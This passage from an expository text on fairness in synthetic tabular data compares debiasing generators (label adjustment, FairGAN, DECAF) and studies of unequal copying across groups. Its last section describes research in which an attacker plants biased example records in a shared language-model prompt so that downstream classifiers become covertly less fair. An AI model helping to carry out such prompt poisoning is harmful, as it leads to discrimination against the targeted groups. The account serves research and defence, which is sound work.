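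The generator first produces an ordinary copy of the data. A model trained on this copy then estimates each artificial person's probability of a positive label. The method adjusts the women's probabilities with a linear function, chosen to make their distribution match the men's as closely as possible. If the top tenth of men have probabilities above 0.8 and the top tenth of women above 0.5, a woman at 0.5 moves to about 0.8. The method then draws each woman's label at random with her new probability and leaves the men's records unchanged.

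This is relabelling applied to generated people. It avoids the problem in the certificate example, where only the groups' averages matched. If the groups' whole distributions match, the same share of each group lies above any given cut-off, so rounding the probabilities to yes or no creates no gap between the groups.

In their 2023 experiments, Krchova and colleagues set aside 20% of the real records for testing and repeated the generation ten times. They measured the absolute gap at 101 cut-offs from 0 to 1 and averaged the results. The table shows results for one of their four classifiers, a boosting model called XGBoost. AUC is the same as AUROC.

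| Training data | Adult: average gap | Adult: AUC | Dutch census: average gap | Dutch census: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.198 | 0.929 | 0.289 | 0.913 |
| Generated, no correction | 0.198 | 0.920 | 0.291 | 0.911 |
| Generated, half correction | 0.094 | 0.911 | 0.142 | 0.901 |
| Generated, full correction | 0.013 | 0.889 | 0.018 | 0.862 |

The other classifiers behaved similarly. With the full correction, the average gap on Adult was between 0.012 and 0.019, and the AUC was about 0.04 lower than with real training data. Krchova and colleagues report a largest loss of 5 percentage points, but the loss for a random forest on the Dutch data was 6 points.

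The averages over cut-offs may slightly understate the gap an employer would see. The classifier accepts everyone at a cut-off of 0 and almost nobody near 1, so the gap is small at both extremes whatever the training data. An employer uses one cut-off, often in the middle.

For fairness to carry over to real people, Krchova and colleagues name two requirements:

- The generator must preserve the distribution of the real data.
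- The classifier must predict the label about as well as the generator does.

The first keeps M* close to M in everything but the label, and the second limits the error bias.

To check the generator, they suggest comparing the real and generated distributions, especially the rates of positive labels among men and women. For the fairness guarantee to transfer, it matters more that the distributions of attributes within each group match, because the method changes the labels anyway.

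The classifier also needs the sex column, or proxies for it, to reproduce the women's adjusted probabilities. So, like random flipping, the method doesn't suit an employer who wants a rule that ignores sex.

Krchova and colleagues contrast their data with "naively fair" data, in which a publisher resamples records until both groups have the same share of positive labels. They write, without testing it, that this fairness does not carry over to classifiers trained on the data. The reweighing argument shows only that it is not guaranteed to carry over. Their claim is too strong as a prediction, because preferential sampling removed most of the gap on unedited Adult records in Kamiran and Calders' experiments.

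### Why the price of fairness differs so much

| Method, on Adult | Gap after training on real records | Gap after training on generated records | Loss compared with real training records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex assigned at random | 0.178 | 0.158 | 1.3 points of accuracy |
| FairGAN | 0.178 | 0.046 | 2.5 points of accuracy |
| DECAF, all arrows required for parity removed | 0.180 | 0.001 | 0.135 of AUROC |
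| Women's labels adjusted, full correction | 0.198 | 0.013 | 0.040 of AUC |

The studies used different classifiers and prepared the data differently, and the last row averages over many cut-offs, so small differences between rows mean little. But DECAF's loss is more than three times the loss from adjusting the women's labels. A larger loss is to be expected because DECAF makes the classifier ignore every attribute that depends on sex, even if it helps predict income. Adjusting the labels lets the classifier keep these attributes and compensates women with higher scores. The certificate example had the same trade-off.

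### Telling unfairness from poor copying

A classifier trained on generated records can fail because the debiasing didn't work or because the generated records poorly match the real ones. To separate these causes, researchers can run the same generator without debiasing.

When Krchova and colleagues' method was tested on Adult, copying alone lowered XGBoost's AUC by 0.009 and left the gap at 0.198. The full correction removed almost the entire gap but lowered the AUC by another 0.031, so most of the loss in AUC came from correcting for fairness.

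In the *FairGAN* experiment, classifiers trained on the ordinary GAN's data had nearly the same accuracy and gap on real records as classifiers trained on real data. The methods with random or shuffled sex failed because they copied the proxies for sex well. The ordinary GAN's result rules out poor copying as the cause.

Classifiers trained on the ordinary GAN's records, however, had a gap of 0.134 on other generated records and 0.171 on real ones, apparently because the generated attributes were less closely tied to sex than the real ones were. A test on generated records can therefore understate discrimination even without debiasing.

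Liu, Deho and colleagues (2025) show in *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?* that poor synthetic data can appear fair. They trained four kinds of classifier on synthetic data from five generators and tested them on real student records. Their fairness score is 1 minus the average of the gaps between groups in error rates, true positive rates, and the curves that plot true positives against false positives. It does not include the risk difference. These are their results for 21,792 US law students, with race as the protected attribute and passing the bar exam as the label.

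| Training data | Fairness score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| CTGAN, a general-purpose GAN | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| ADS-GAN, designed for privacy | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| DistilGPT2, a small language model | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| DECAF | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| PATE-GAN, designed for strong privacy | 0.90 | 0.57 |

The two fairest generators also produced the least accurate classifiers. PATE-GAN is not designed for fairness, but the classifiers trained on its data were close to guessing. A classifier that guesses finds the same share of positive cases in every group and ranks people equally badly in all of them, which eliminates two of the three fairness gaps.

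The same caution applies to DECAF's scores. On a Portuguese dataset of 395 mathematics students, classifiers trained on DECAF's data had an AUROC of 0.47, while those trained on real data had 0.97. On records from the Open University, a British distance-learning university, the scores were 0.51 and 0.62. DECAF's classifiers therefore did about as well as guessing on both datasets. The study didn't test DECAF without debiasing, so we can't tell how much of the loss comes from the removed arrows and how much from a poor copy of the data or a wrong graph. Each generator also ran only once per dataset, which makes the results for the 395 students especially uncertain.

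CTGAN failed in the opposite way. On the law data, classifiers trained on its synthetic records ranked people almost as well as those trained on real records, but their fairness score was 0.12 lower, which a publisher who checked only overall accuracy would have missed.

The study also applied editing methods to the generated records and concluded that these methods improve fairness more on generated data than on real data. For CTGAN's law records, reweighing raised the fairness score by 21.5%, compared with 5.7% for the real records, but the generated records started from a much lower score. After reweighing, the scores were about 0.91 and 0.92, so the larger improvement mostly reversed the loss of fairness caused by the generator.

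### When a generator copies one group worse than another

Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, study this kind of damage separately from debiasing. They treat the real data as correct and ask how much each group loses when a classifier learns from generated records instead. A generator is fair in their sense if all groups lose equally, even if the real data was discriminatory, so classifiers trained on its records can still violate demographic parity.

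The experiments predicted income using almost 490,000 records from a US population survey, with about ten times as many white people as Black people. The generators choose a graph of relationships between the columns and estimate probabilities from it. Some also add random noise to protect privacy.

Training on data from AIM, one of the best generators, run without privacy noise, lowered the AUROC on real test records by 0.007 for white men, 0.011 for white women, 0.013 for Black men and 0.015 for Black women. These losses are small, but about twice as large for Black people as for white men. The order of the groups depended on the generator. With MST, a simpler generator, the AUROC fell more for women of both races than for men.

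The differences were larger in the generated records. Andrey and colleagues compared real and generated records two columns at a time and averaged the total variation distance over all pairs. For AIM without noise, the average was about 0.03 for white people and between 0.11 and 0.12 for Black people. The distance for all columns together is at least as large, and it limits how far a group's acceptance rate can differ between M* and M. A fairness check on the generated records may therefore be much less reliable for the smaller group.

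Tests on artificial data showed two causes whose effects add together. A small group provides fewer records to learn from, and a simple generator may be unable to represent a group whose attributes are related in complicated ways. Privacy noise can make both problems worse.

Training a separate generator for each group helped in some cases, such as AIM without noise, where it reduced the distance for Black people to about 0.03. But for most other generators, it made the losses in AUROC more unequal. With one, the loss fell from 0.054 to 0.027 for white men and rose from 0.061 to 0.083 for Black men. Copying a group more faithfully, as measured on pairs of columns, does not always produce a better classifier for that group.

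### Records written by language models

A language model can generate records from a few dozen examples in its prompt, without further training. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely four models, including Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen-70B, reproduce discrimination in the examples.

One test on Adult used prompts that called for equal numbers of men and women and varied the share of high earners among the women in the examples. The share of high earners among the generated women rose in proportion, while the share among the generated men stayed near one half. The generated data matched the examples more closely when the prompt contained more of them, which helps if the examples represent the population and hurts if they are skewed.

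The models also copied patterns that a comparison of men and women would not show. Recasens and colleagues raised the incomes of Black women and white men in the examples and lowered those of white women and Black men. The generated records had the same pattern, which was stronger with longer prompts.

Recasens and colleagues then considered a service where several users contribute examples to the prompt and one of them wants to harm a particular group. For the COMPAS data, this attacker adds plausible records of African-American defendants who reoffended. The researchers trained classifiers on the generated records and tested them on real ones. They report that an attacker who controls a small part of the prompt can make these classifiers less fair without a visible loss in overall performance.

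Cleaning the examples or adding instructions to the prompt reduced the disparities, but no single defence controlled all the fairness measures without reducing performance. Even when a defence enforced equal rates between groups, the generated records still contained the relationships that the attacker had planted among several attributes, and a classifier could still learn them.
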